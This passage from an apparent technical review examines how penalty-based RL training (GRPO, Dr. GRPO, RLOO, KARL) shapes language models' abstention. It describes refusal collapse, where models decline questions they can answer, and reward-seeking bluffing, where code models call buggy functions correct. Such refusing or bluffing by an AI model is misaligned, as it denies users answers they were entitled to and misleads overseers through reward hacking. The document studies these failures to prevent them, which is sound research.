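Higher penalties made the answers given more accurate in both subjects, but the medical model lost more correct answers for each wrong answer removed. On MATH, raising λ from 0 to 1 cut wrong answers by 5.2 percentage points and correct answers by only 0.9. On the medical questions, the same change cut wrong answers by 28 percentage points and correct answers by 18. At λ = 5, the medical model was right 87% of the time when it answered, but it answered one question in fourteen. With 5 points deducted for each error, it scored only about 1.6 points more per 100 questions than a model that always abstained.

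Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether the models abstained on the right questions by giving the questions they abstained on to the model trained without a penalty. On MATH, that model solved 88.5% of all problems but only 33.6% of those on which the λ = 1 model usually abstained. The difference was smaller on the medical questions, where it answered 50.1% of all questions correctly and 37.6% of those on which the λ = 1 model usually abstained. At high penalties, the models also withheld many answers they could probably have got right. The unpenalised model solved 75.2% of the MATH problems on which the λ = 10 model abstained.

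If training worked perfectly, each model would outscore the others at the penalty it was trained with. On MATH this held for three of the five penalties. The λ = 1 model narrowly beat the λ = 2 model at a penalty of 2, and the λ = 2 model beat the λ = 5 model at a penalty of 5. Mohamadi and colleagues chose the saved version of each model by its score on the same MATH problems, so these small differences deserve little weight. They recommend choosing λ by measuring errors and abstentions on trial questions instead of relying on the formula alone.

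Mohamadi and colleagues also query the models in turn, which they call a cascade. Each question goes first to the λ = 10 model, and if that model abstains, the question passes to the model with the next lower penalty. On MATH, the full cascade answered 90.0% of problems correctly with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts by the unpenalised model did slightly better, at 91.1%, but needed ten times as many queries.

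The last model in the cascade, trained without a penalty, answers almost everything that reaches it and raises the error rate back to 10.0%. Without it, the cascade gets 88.5% correct and 6.9% wrong. The λ = 1 model alone does nearly as well, with 87.6% correct and 6.3% wrong.

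## How the training algorithm can cancel the penalty weight

The model learns from advantages, not directly from rewards. GRPO computes an advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation, and the division can remove the penalty weight λ completely. When it does, raising λ from 1 to 9 has no effect on training, although the designer expects a wrong answer to count nine times as much.

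### Groups with only two different rewards

Suppose the responses in a group earn only two different rewards, a higher one H and a lower one L, and a fraction f of them earn H. Then

mean = fH + (1 − f)L

standard deviation = (H − L) × √(f(1 − f))

A response that earns H is (1 − f)(H − L) above the mean, and one that earns L is f(H − L) below it. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels H − L and leaves

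advantage of H = √((1 − f)/f)

advantage of L = −√(f/(1 − f))

He et al. point out that these advantages depend on how many responses earned each reward, but not on how far apart the rewards are.

For example, suppose a model responds to a question eight times, abstaining seven times and answering wrongly once. Here f is 7/8, so the wrong answer's advantage is −√7, or about −2.65, and each abstention's is about +0.38, whether λ is 1 or 9. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean (mean-centring), the wrong answer's advantage is −0.875 when λ is 1 and −7.875 when λ is 9.

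*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. The penalty weight λ therefore has no effect on the size of either advantage.

In larger groups, λ can affect the advantages only if all three outcomes occur. Even then, the division weakens the effect of λ. The table shows a group with one correct answer, one wrong answer and six abstentions.

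| Response | Divided, λ = 1 | Divided, λ = 9 | Mean-centred, λ = 1 | Mean-centred, λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.00 | +0.66 | +1 | +2 |
| Abstention | 0 | +0.33 | 0 | +1 |
| Wrong | −2.00 | −2.63 | −1 | −8 |

With the division, a ninefold penalty makes the wrong answer's advantage only about a third more negative, but it cuts the correct answer's advantage by two thirds. He and colleagues found that groups with all three outcomes were rare in their training runs and became rarer over time.

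### An effective penalty of 1

Che and colleagues worked out what the cancellation does to the answering threshold when a model seldom answers a question. Most groups then contain only abstentions and provide no training signal, and nearly all the others contain a single answer. In a group of G responses, a lone answer has an advantage of +√(G − 1) if it is correct and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. On average, its advantage is

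q√(G − 1) − (1 − q)√(G − 1) = (2q − 1)√(G − 1)

This is positive when q is above 1/2, which is the threshold for a penalty of 1.

With a penalty of λ = 4.5 for a wrong answer, the designer wants the model to abstain unless its probability q of being correct is above 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. But dividing by the group's standard deviation pushes a model that seldom answers towards answering any question with q above 0.50. If q is 0.7, answering loses 0.65 points on average, yet when only one of eight sampled responses gives an answer, that response has an average advantage of about +1.06. The model therefore learns to give some of the answers that the penalty was meant to discourage.

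The error reverses when λ is below 1. With λ = 0.25, the intended threshold is 20%, but if the model seldom answers, training discourages it from answering questions with q between 0.20 and 0.50. At λ = 1, the intended and effective penalties are the same, so this problem does not affect TruthRL's standard reward.

The push towards answering weakens as the model answers more often, because groups then contain several answers and λ starts to matter again. On questions with q between 0.50 and 0.82, the two effects balance, and the model still gives unwanted answers at a rate that Che and colleagues show is proportional to 1/G when the group size G is large.

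In small groups, the balance point can be high. Suppose λ is 4.5, q is 0.7, and each of eight responses independently has the same chance of being an answer. The advantages, summed over every possible group, push the model towards answering until it answers about 70% of the time, although it should always abstain.

When groups are large and contain many answers, the division preserves the threshold but weakens the effect of raising λ. Che and colleagues calculated the push towards abstaining for q = 0.3 in groups of 256 where 5% of responses were answers. Raising λ from 1 to 50 made the push about 87 times stronger without the division and about twice as strong with it.

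### Checks on the calculation

Che and colleagues first checked the formula by listing every possible group outcome and weighting each by its probability. At very low answer rates, the result matched (2q − 1)√(G − 1) to three decimal places for penalties of 1, 2, 4.5 and 9.

They then repeated the check with Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers to trivia questions, using a program to grade the answers in advance. They kept the language model fixed and trained a four-parameter component that chose whether to answer or abstain. They varied the answer rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tried groups of 64 and 256 with penalties of 1, 4 and 9.

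Below a certain answer rate, changing the penalty weight λ changed the push by no more than the preset tolerance. That threshold was 3.79 times lower with groups of 256 than with groups of 64, close to the predicted factor of 4.

These checks support the calculation but do not show a full language model learning the wrong threshold. Che and colleagues ran their full-model experiments with a method that omits the division.

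He and colleagues provide evidence from full training runs. Their method, RLEC, removes the division and trains one model to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt. The target determines λ. When they put the division back, the model's abstention rates for targets of 10%, 50% and 90% were nearly identical throughout training.

The cancellation is sometimes less complete. When Wei and colleagues used GRPO to train separate models, each with a fixed reward for abstaining, a higher reward still led to more abstentions. A fixed reward may be easier to learn because every group with all three outcomes reflects the same threshold, whereas RLEC's model has to learn many thresholds at once.

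### Different success rates across questions

The division can also shift the threshold when answers are common. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) calculated this shift for a logic task in *Honesty Is a Race*. The model could make a claim that always earned a fixed reward b, or attempt a proof that earned r if a checker accepted it and nothing otherwise. This is equivalent to choosing between abstaining and answering, because adding λ to each of the usual three rewards gives λ for abstaining, 1 + λ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

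Their model succeeded in 77% of its attempts. With mean-centring, the average push favoured attempts when r was more than about 1.3 times b, which matches the expected rewards. With the division and groups of eight, it favoured attempts whenever r was larger than b. A penalty of 9 makes r about 1.11 times b, so mean-centring would favour abstaining and the division would favour answering.

The difference arises because some questions are much easier than others. If every attempt in a group succeeds and r is only slightly larger than b, the rewards are close together. Dividing by their small standard deviation makes even a tiny gain push the model strongly towards attempting. Two sets of training questions with the same average success rate can therefore have different thresholds. Bottman and Oblomkov did not test this by training a model with the division.

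The division also links the rewards to one another. In *TIAR* (2026), a method for training abstention, the reward for abstaining depends on how often the model gets a question right. Raising that reward on hard questions also raises the group's mean reward and changes its standard deviation, which lowers the advantage of correct answers. Compared directly with TruthRL's reward, this reward slightly improved abstention but reduced accuracy by 0.76%.

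Rewards for stated probabilities have a similar problem. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes training GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events, with and without the division. The division made the model's probabilities too extreme and less accurate, but hardly changed how often its top prediction was right.

### Methods that keep the penalty

The simplest remedy is to omit the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") does this but still subtracts the group's mean reward. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) instead compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group.

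These two methods give almost the same advantages. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that

mean-centred advantage = ((G − 1)/G) × RLOO advantage

The factor is the same for every response in the group, so a small change in the learning rate compensates for it. The table uses the earlier group of seven abstentions and one wrong answer, and includes DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps the division but discards groups in which all rewards are identical.

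| Method | Treatment of rewards | Wrong answer's advantage, λ = 1 | Wrong answer's advantage, λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| DAPO | As GRPO, but discard groups with identical rewards | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| Dr. GRPO | Subtract the mean | −0.875 | −7.875 |
| RLOO | Subtract the mean of the other responses | −1 | −9 |

Experiments without the division show that λ can have a large effect. Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, and different penalties produced clearly different models. Bottman and Oblomkov used mean-centring to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Before training, the model got 70.1% of its answers right, so the break-even penalty was 0.701/0.299, or 2.34.

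After 100 training steps at a quarter of the break-even penalty, the model abstained on 1% of test problems in one run and 3% in another. At four times the break-even penalty, it abstained on at least 99% in both runs. At 1.25 times, it still answered 94% of the problems. The formula predicts that the original model would abstain at this penalty, but training improved its accuracy enough to make answering worthwhile.

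### What removing the division costs

Without the division, a large penalty also produces large updates. In the example with one wrong answer, raising λ from 1 to 9 makes every advantage nine times larger. The number of such groups differs between batches, so the size of the updates can vary sharply from step to step. He and colleagues found that the model's abstention rate fluctuated widely when they used the full penalty throughout training.

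In their method, the penalty weight λ varies between questions, so questions with high penalties can dominate the updates. Multiplying all rewards by the same constant does not correct this imbalance. With a fixed λ, dividing all rewards by 9, for example, limits the size of the updates but also makes the signal from groups containing only correct answers and abstentions nine times weaker.

The same instability may explain the sharp rise in abstentions in Mohamadi and colleagues' logic-puzzle experiments at penalties of 10 and 20. They did not run the same penalties with the division, so the cause is uncertain. Keeping λ does not prevent the drift to refusing everything, which Che and colleagues also observed with RLOO.

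Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, also gives more weight to questions that a model almost always or almost never gets right. For rewards of 1 and 0, Bay and Yearick show that the size of GRPO's update is proportional to the standard deviation, while the update in Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, is proportional to its square. The standard deviation is at most 0.5 here, so squaring it shrinks the update by the largest proportion when nearly all responses get the same reward.

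In a calculation based on success rates from 215,608 maths problems, very easy and very hard problems supplied 24.7% of the training signal with the division and 13.9% without it. In a simulated training run, GRPO improved the success rate on the hardest problems, while Dr. GRPO made little progress on them.

Removing the division can also cause problems when training combines several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) reports a test that trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to use software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for formatting. With GRPO, 76.3% of the outputs had the correct format, but without the division none did, although accuracy was about the same. This matters for factuality training, which often includes a formatting reward.

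The best choice also depends on how reliable the rewards are. According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), the division helps when differences between rewards are reliable, but amplifies noise when rewards are close together and inaccurate. In its experiments with a learned reward model, removing the division improved the quality and variety of responses.

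### Discarding groups with identical rewards

DAPO discards any group in which all responses receive the same reward, because it provides no training signal, and samples a new group to replace it. Such groups can be very common. If a model answers a question once in a thousand attempts and otherwise abstains, 99.2% of groups of eight responses contain only abstentions.

Discarding these groups does not restore the effect of λ, because their advantages were already zero. In the remaining groups, advantages are still divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a single wrong answer among seven abstentions has an advantage of −2.65 whatever the size of the penalty.

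It also doesn't change how far the model moves for a given amount of sampling. In this example, DAPO has to sample about 125 groups to find one whose responses get different rewards. GRPO would find the same number of useful groups among those 125, but would average their effect with that of the empty ones. Che and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, the expected movement per sampled response is the same for both methods. DAPO takes fewer, larger steps, so it can look faster on a graph of training steps even though it needs just as many responses.

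## How training can end in constant refusal or constant guessing

Even when the training algorithm keeps the full size of the penalty, a model can end training in refusal collapse, where it abstains on nearly every question, including ones it can answer, or in constant guessing, where it almost never abstains. Both can happen under a reward whose ideal policy answers some questions and abstains on others, because training changes the model in small steps and can stall before reaching that policy.

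### Three conditions for refusal collapse

Che and colleagues prove that an error penalty can produce refusal collapse when three conditions all hold. In the class of models they analyse, removing any one condition prevents the collapse.

- Answering every question loses points on average, which means that the model's average accuracy is below the answering threshold.
- All questions share one mechanism for deciding whether to answer, so a training step on one question also changes the decision on others.
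- Abstaining is an action that the model takes in place of an answer.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4.5 and a refusal scores 0. Answering then beats refusing only when the model's chance of being right, q, is above 82%. The model has a 25% chance of being right on four fifths of the questions and a 95% chance on the rest. Answering earns 5.5q − 4.5 points on average, which is −3.13 on a hard question and +0.73 on an easy one. A model that answers everything averages −2.36 points per question, one that refuses everything gets 0, and the ideal model, which answers only the easy questions, averages 0.15. Moving from answering everything to refusing everything therefore raises the average by 2.36 points, and answering the easy questions would add only 0.15 more.

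Che and colleagues prove that a model that could adjust its decision on each question separately would still end up close to the ideal threshold rule when the KL penalty is weak. But a real network uses the same weights for every question, and at first it may separate easy questions from hard ones poorly. The quickest way to lose fewer points is then to refuse more often on easy and hard questions alike. In the example, the hard questions push the shared decision towards refusal about 17 times as strongly as the easy ones push it towards answering.

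The proof also assumes that the shared mechanism has a limited range, which caps how differently the model can treat two questions. When Che and colleagues removed that cap in a simulation, the model recovered and reached the ideal score.

### Why the reward signal and the KL penalty fade together

Let g be the chance that the model answers a question. The network computes a number v, the log-odds of answering, and v determines g:

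g = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ)

A small change in v changes g by g(1 − g) times as much. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts.

The average reward on the question is g × m, where m is the average reward for answering. Training shifts v in proportion to the slope of that reward, which is

reward signal = g(1 − g) × m

The KL penalty should pull the model back towards its starting behaviour. Che and colleagues show that its pull contains the same factor:

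KL pull = g(1 − g) × β(v₀ − v)

Here v₀ is the starting value of v, and β is the weight of the penalty. The table shows the results of both formulas for one of the easy questions above, with β = 0.01 and a model that originally answered the question 99% of the time.

| Chance of answering | Reward signal towards answering | KL pull towards answering |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.011 |
| 1% | 0.0072 | 0.00091 |
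| 0.01% | 0.000072 | 0.000014 |

The KL pull weakens as the model drifts from its starting point. Between the first and last rows, v₀ − v triples, which strengthens the pull, but g(1 − g) shrinks by a factor of 2,500.

The reward signal fades because the model learns only from responses it samples. If it answers once in 10,000 attempts, almost every sample is a refusal that earns 0, which doesn't show what an answer would have earned. The KL penalty also fades, because it weights each response by the current model's probability of giving it, so answers that have become very rare hardly count.

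The total KL penalty for refusing everything is also small. For a model that started out answering 99% of questions, the divergence at complete refusal is ln(100), or about 4.6, which gives a penalty of 0.046 points at a β of 0.01. In the example, refusing everything avoids a loss of more than 2 points per question. Swapping the two models in the formula would make the penalty grow without limit as answers disappear. Che and colleagues calculate that this reversed penalty would keep the answer rate above a floor proportional to β, but standard training does not use it. They also show that an entropy bonus, a common extra reward for varied responses, fades in the same way as the usual KL penalty.

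### Why the average reward still rises

A developer watching the training reward would see it rise steadily during the collapse. In the example, the average reward starts near −2.36 and climbs towards 0 as the model stops answering.

Che and colleagues also derive the speed of the climb. When g is small, v falls at a rate proportional to g, so g shrinks at a rate proportional to g². This makes g roughly proportional to 1 divided by the elapsed training time. The average loss follows the same pattern, so cutting it to a tenth takes about ten times as much training. In their simulation, the loss was 0.0071 points at time 100 and 0.0005 at time 1,000.

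The reward curve therefore rises quickly and flattens just below zero, much as it might in a successful run. Measuring coverage on questions the model is known to answer correctly would distinguish this run from a successful one.

Training eventually moves a model out of complete refusal, but very slowly. Easy questions still push the model weakly towards answering, and the shared mechanism gradually learns to separate them from hard ones. The time this takes grows exponentially with the separation required. In one simulation, half the questions had a 90% chance of a correct answer and half had a 20% chance. With a penalty of 4.5 and a clear internal signal distinguishing the two groups, the ideal model would have answered 46.9% of the questions. After 10,000 units of training time, the trained model's preferred response to every question was still to refuse.

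### Collapse in Qwen2.5

Che and colleagues then tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with trivia questions from two public datasets. On about 80% of the training questions, the model was right 15% to 35% of the time, and on the rest it was right at least 90% of the time. The answering threshold was 82%. The first token of each response had to be a symbol for either answering or refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability of answering from the model's output.

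On 500 easy questions that were not in the training set, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002.

The model could still answer the questions correctly. When the researchers forced it to answer and sampled 256 responses per question, 94% to 97% were correct. In each run, accuracy stayed above the 82% threshold on at least 432 of the 500 questions at every check, even after allowing for sampling error.

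A control run used the same questions and random numbers and kept the KL penalty, but removed the reward signal from the hard questions. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three repetitions, so the earlier refusals had spread from hard questions to easy ones.

At the end of training, the size of the reward signal was 0 in the collapsed models and 108 in a control run at the same step. The KL penalty's pull on the decision to answer was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

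Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained once, also collapsed within ten steps, although it had started out more cautious and answered only about half of the easy questions. It answered about one in 10,000 for some 6,000 steps, then partly recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so the model still refused many questions it could answer. Its control run answered 93% of them after ten steps and nearly all soon afterwards.

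These experiments show that collapse can happen in a language model, but they provide little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary training. Che and colleagues chose the mix of questions to meet their first condition, used only Qwen2.5 models and asked only short questions. The restricted refusal format is the largest limitation. A deployed model can word a refusal in many ways, often after several paragraphs of reasoning, and nobody has tested whether its refusals would spread as quickly.

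The first condition is easy to meet, at least on hard questions. When AA-Omniscience launched, only three of the models tested scored above zero. Che and colleagues argue that training on such questions with a penalty of 1 would initially push the others towards refusal, assuming each model abstains when its confidence is below a fixed level.

### The same problem with other safe options

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, describe a similar collapse with any safe option a model can choose when it might fail, such as undoing its changes to a database. Their rewards are 1 for success, c for the safe option and 0 for an error, so c is the answering threshold. They prove that the training signal fades whenever one outcome becomes nearly certain, so a model that always guesses can also get stuck.

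They trained a small network to cross a maze, where it could head for the goal or for a safe square that was easy to reach. With RLOO, the network always went to the safe square at every tested value of c from 0.3 upwards. At 0.1 it almost never went there, and at 0.2 it had some success at the maze but soon stopped improving. A useful mixture appeared when c was below the network's success rate. Entropy bonuses did not help, as Che and colleagues' analysis predicts. RLOO could also end in constant abstention when Arora and colleagues trained language models on mathematics.

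Their remedy changes what training maximises. Instead of the average reward, it uses

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(chance of no error)

The slope of a logarithm is 1 divided by its argument, so the signal from each success grows as successes become rarer, which cancels the fading. On problems from AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% compared with rewarding only correct answers, and lowered the success rate by just 3.1 percentage points. The method still depends on sampling, because if every response in a group is an abstention, all of them get the same weight and the group provides no signal.

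### When a bluff pays more than an honest attempt

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov study rewards that can push a model towards constant guessing. In one task, a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. If the model calls the function buggy and supplies an input on which it fails, a program can check the claim, but no finite set of tests can prove that a function is correct.

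Their reward pays r for a verdict of "buggy" if the checker accepts the failing input, and nothing if it does not. A verdict of "correct" always pays b. On a buggy function, "correct" is therefore a bluff with a guaranteed payoff. If the checker accepts a share p of the model's honest attempts, an attempt earns pr on average, so honesty should survive when

pr / b > 1

Adding λ to each value of the usual abstention reward gives the same structure, with r = 1 + λ and b = λ. The condition becomes

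p > λ / (1 + λ)

This is the same as the answering threshold, except that it uses the model's average accuracy instead of its chance of being right on one question. It is the exact opposite of Che and colleagues' first condition, which is that answering everything loses points.

Whether a model learns to bluff or refuse depends on which response earns a guaranteed reward. In the code task, an unsupported claim earns it, so a model on the wrong side of the threshold learns to bluff. In abstention training, "I don't know" earns it, so the model learns to refuse.

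The table shows two code models after 100 training steps (200 for Phi-3.5 at a ratio of 1.25). Each cell gives the share of buggy functions the model called buggy, then the share of correct functions it called correct.

| pr/b | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% / 80% | 65% / 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% / 100% | 3% / 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% / 97% | 49% / 94% |
| 2 | 74% / 79% | 66% / 78% |
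| 3 | 93% / 45% | 87% / 52% |

At a ratio of 0.95, both models called almost everything correct. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed on the code task, a logic task or abstention on maths problems. The evidence for the exact threshold is weaker, because each code result comes from a single run and the models have at most 3.8 billion parameters.

### Abstention on maths problems at four penalties

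In Bottman and Oblomkov's GSM8K runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B started with an accuracy of 70.1%, which corresponds to a critical penalty of 2.34. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of test problems.

| Penalty relative to 2.34 | Penalty weight λ | Answering threshold | Abstained after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 0.8 times | 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 1.25 times | 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
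| 4 times | 9.38 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

A single average determined whether the model answered or abstained on nearly every problem. At the two lower penalties, the model came close to constant guessing. It answered almost everything, including most problems on which its chance of being right was below the threshold and abstaining would have given a higher expected reward. At four times the critical penalty, it abstained even on problems that it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

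In the run at 1.25 times the critical penalty, the reward initially favoured refusal, but accuracy passed the required 75% within 40 steps. Skipping hard problems doesn't fully explain this rise, because accuracy also rose from 71% to 79% in a run at the lowest penalty, where the model skipped almost none. At four times the critical penalty, accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other, well short of the required 90%. The model had stopped answering by step 50 in one run and step 80 in the other.

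### Testing whether improvement rescues a run

Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between rising accuracy and disappearing attempts. To test the idea, they compared their checker with a lottery that rewards honest attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. Both rewards therefore have the same average value at the start, but only the checker rewards the model for getting better.

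The comparison used a logic task in which a 3-billion-parameter model decides whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. When the conclusion does not follow, the honest response is to say so and list everything that does follow, and the bluff is to claim that the conclusion follows.

Nine pairs of runs, each with one checker run and one lottery run, had a ratio below 1. Five of the checker runs stayed mostly honest or recovered, two had no clear outcome and two collapsed. All nine lottery runs collapsed. At a ratio of 0.95, honesty in the four checker runs fell to between 6% and 48%, then rose to between 68% and 85%. By the end, the checker accepted about 90% of these four runs' attempts, compared with 77% of the original model's. Attempting easier problems accounted for only about one percentage point of that difference.

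Near the threshold, the outcome depends partly on chance. At 0.93, one of two runs with the checker recovered within 100 steps and the other did not. Bottman and Oblomkov did not run a lottery for abstention, so the causal evidence for their explanation of the maths result comes from the logic task.

### Paying too much for the honest verdict

In the last row of the code table, where honest attempts earned three times as much as bluffs on average, both models flagged most buggy functions but also called about half of the correct ones buggy. A larger reward for honest attempts is therefore not always safer, although the inequality suggests it is.

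Training on either correct or buggy functions also changes a model's verdicts on the other kind. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this effect from the models' gradients, which are the directions in which training adjusts the weights. In both code models, a training step on correct functions moved the verdict on buggy ones about 90% to 100% as far as a step on buggy functions did. From this, they predicted that verdicts on correct functions would start to get worse at a ratio of about 2.2, which fits the results at ratios of 2 and 3.

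The sharing also explains why honesty can fall at first when the ratio is above 1. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy functions that the Qwen coder called buggy dropped from 66% to 0% by step 30, then climbed to 39%. Training on correct functions initially pushed every verdict towards "correct". Training only on buggy functions removed the drop, but within 30 steps the model called every function buggy.

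These measurements support Che and colleagues' assumption that a model uses the same decision mechanism across questions, although they cover verdicts on code rather than refusals. The maths experiment could not show a similar side effect of excessive reward, because every problem in it has an answer.

### Starting generously and then cutting the payoff

If accuracy has to rise before attempts disappear, a designer can let it rise first. Bottman and Oblomkov propose a schedule with two stages:

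1. Train with the checker at a payoff for which pr/b is above 1.
2. Measure the model's new success rate, and cut the payoff to the target once pr/b at the target would also be above 1.

They tested it on the harder version of the logic task, where the original model's success rate was 66%. A first stage that rewarded only valid proofs raised the rate to 77%. With the target payoff, the ratio was 0.92 for the original model and 1.07 for the improved one. In three runs, the improved model stayed at least 67% honest throughout and finished between 78% and 82%. The original model, trained with the target payoff from the start, fell to between 4% and 15% honest and finished between 20% and 47%.

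In one run with the schedule on the easier version, honesty stayed between 89% and 99% after the cut. When the first stage used the lottery instead, the success rate did not improve, and honesty fell to 29% before recovering to 83%.

For abstention, the equivalent would be to start with a small penalty and raise it as accuracy improves. At the 79% accuracy in the maths experiment, the penalty could be as high as about 3.8, but not the 9.38 that caused collapse. Nobody has tested this schedule on abstention, though the pilot study for KARL also suggests that early refusals are a danger.

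### When rising accuracy is enough

The distance between a model's accuracy and the threshold matters most. The maths run that recovered had to gain 5 percentage points to reach the threshold, while the runs that collapsed had to gain 20. In Che and colleagues' trivia experiment, average accuracy was more than 35 points below the threshold, even after they corrected for answers the grading program wrongly rejected.

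How quickly a model improves also matters, because it stops improving once it stops answering. Che and colleagues simulated a model with no ceiling on its accuracy. By the time its average reward had risen back to zero, its accuracy had increased by 0.005, but it needed to increase by 0.27 to escape the first condition.

Constant refusal or guessing is harder to avoid on factual questions than on maths problems, because reinforcement learning can improve reasoning but adds few missing facts. Training with the two-outcome reward raised Llama's accuracy on CRAG by only 2.7 points without retrieval. Mohamadi and colleagues found a similar contrast with a penalty of 10, which makes answering worthwhile only if the model is at least 91% sure. Their MATH model still answered about two thirds of the problems, while their medical model, which was far less accurate even without a penalty, answered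 almost no questions. Much of that refusal may be justified, since the medical model probably had few answers it was 91% sure of.

A model can also recover by learning which questions to answer, without becoming more accurate. Che and colleagues explain the late recovery of Qwen2.5-7B this way. Mohamadi and colleagues give a similar explanation for their logic-puzzle model that briefly refused almost all easy puzzles. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that rising accuracy could produce the same pattern, and no experiment has distinguished between the two explanations.

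### Why TruthRL did not collapse

TruthRL uses a three-outcome reward and a KL penalty, yet its models kept answering. Che and colleagues point out that its penalty of 1 for wrong answers equals GRPO's effective penalty. They also suggest that the models may not have lost points by answering every training question, particularly when they had retrieved documents.

Wei and colleagues' results support this only in part. Their two-outcome versions of Llama and Qwen answer almost every question, so their results show the reward for always answering. With retrieval, both models gave more correct than wrong answers on CRAG, so the first condition for collapse did not hold. Without retrieval, both gave more wrong than correct answers, so answering everything lost points, but the three-outcome versions of Llama and Qwen still answered 55% and 34% of the questions, respectively.

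The size of the loss is a more likely explanation. Those models lost 0.14 and 0.29 points per question by answering everything, compared with more than 2 in the example of collapse above. In Che and colleagues' simulations, with an average accuracy of 55%, answering everything loses points at any penalty above about 1.2. Yet at penalties up to 3.5, the model was answering some questions within 10 units of training time. At 4.5, this took at least 30,000 units, and in some settings the model had not recovered after 10 million. TruthRL's success is therefore good evidence that a penalty of 1 can be safe, but little evidence that much larger penalties are.

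## Penalties that vary by question, training stage or user request

A fixed penalty λ sets the same answering threshold for every user, although errors are far more serious for some users than for others. Keeping λ fixed throughout training can also make the model refuse every question early on, when it is less accurate, even if that penalty suits the finished model.

The case for varying the penalty with a question's difficulty is weaker than it looks. *TIAR* objects that the rewards 1, 0 and −1 treat all questions as equally difficult, because they set the same threshold for answering, a 50% chance of being right. But a model that follows this threshold already abstains more on hard questions, where it is less likely to be right. The correction in *TIAR* also leaves the threshold at 50%. It adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of an abstention, where p is the share of the group's answers that are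 correct. Treated as a reward, abstaining then earns 1 − 2p and answering earns 2p − 1 on average, and the two are equal when p is 50%. The correction therefore only strengthens the incentive to make the better choice. In a single training run, it improved abstention on only 17 of 31 datasets.

Question difficulty can still help set penalties during training, when the aim is to keep a model from refusing by default before it has learned which questions it can answer.

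### KARL: rewarding abstention only when every attempt fails

In a pilot study for KARL, Gao and colleagues tested the fixed three-outcome reward by training Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions without retrieval. When only correct answers earned points, abstentions soon disappeared and accuracy rose steadily. When correct answers earned 1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1, abstentions climbed quickly and accuracy fell. At a batch size of 64, the smallest they tried, the model ended up abstaining on every question and stopped learning. Larger batches avoided complete collapse, but accuracy still dropped early in training.

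To find the cause, they sampled a group of eight responses to each question from Llama and Qwen2.5-7B. Of the groups that can change how often a model abstains, the most common kind contained only wrong answers and abstentions. These groups always reinforce abstaining, so early training mostly pushes the model towards refusal. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap. Llama also got more questions wrong than right before training, which meets one of Che and colleagues' conditions for refusal collapse.

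KARL replaces the fixed reward with one that depends on a running estimate of what the model knows. At each step, the estimate is simply whether any of the eight sampled responses is correct:

- If at least one is correct, a correct answer earns +1, and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1.
- If none is correct, an abstention earns +1 and a wrong answer −1.

Wei and colleagues used a similar test to label unknown questions, but they fixed the labels before training. KARL repeats the test with new responses, so the reward changes as the model improves. *REIN* (2026) also counts a question as known if any sampled answer is correct, and notes that the result depends on the number of samples and how they are drawn. The model may still be able to answer a question that fails the test.

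This reward also sets a threshold above which answering is better than abstaining. Suppose the model abstains in one of eight responses to a question and answers in the other seven, and each answer has probability q of being correct. The abstention earns +1 only if all seven answers are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)⁷. Answering instead would earn +1 with probability q. The two choices are equally good when (1 − q)⁷ = q, so the threshold is about 20%, far below the fixed reward's 50%. The threshold rises as the model abstains more, because fewer attempts are less likely to include a correct answer. If the model answers only one time in ten, the threshold is about 63%.

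With groups of four, the first figure would be 32% instead of 20%, so smaller groups should make the model more cautious. When Gao and colleagues used groups of four instead of eight, Llama did abstain more often, on 57% of questions rather than 41%, and its correct answers fell from 42.7% to 32.2%.

Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use the new reward, and the other half use a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else, including abstaining. In the second, all questions use the new reward. This order resembles the generous-then-cut schedule, since the model first improves its accuracy and only later gets the full incentive to abstain. The table shows the results on NaturalQuestions, with the percentage correct listed first and the percentage wrong second.

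| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.7 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 44.5 |
| Fixed three-outcome reward | 34.9 / 11.5 | 11.9 / 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 | 26.3 / 24.2 |

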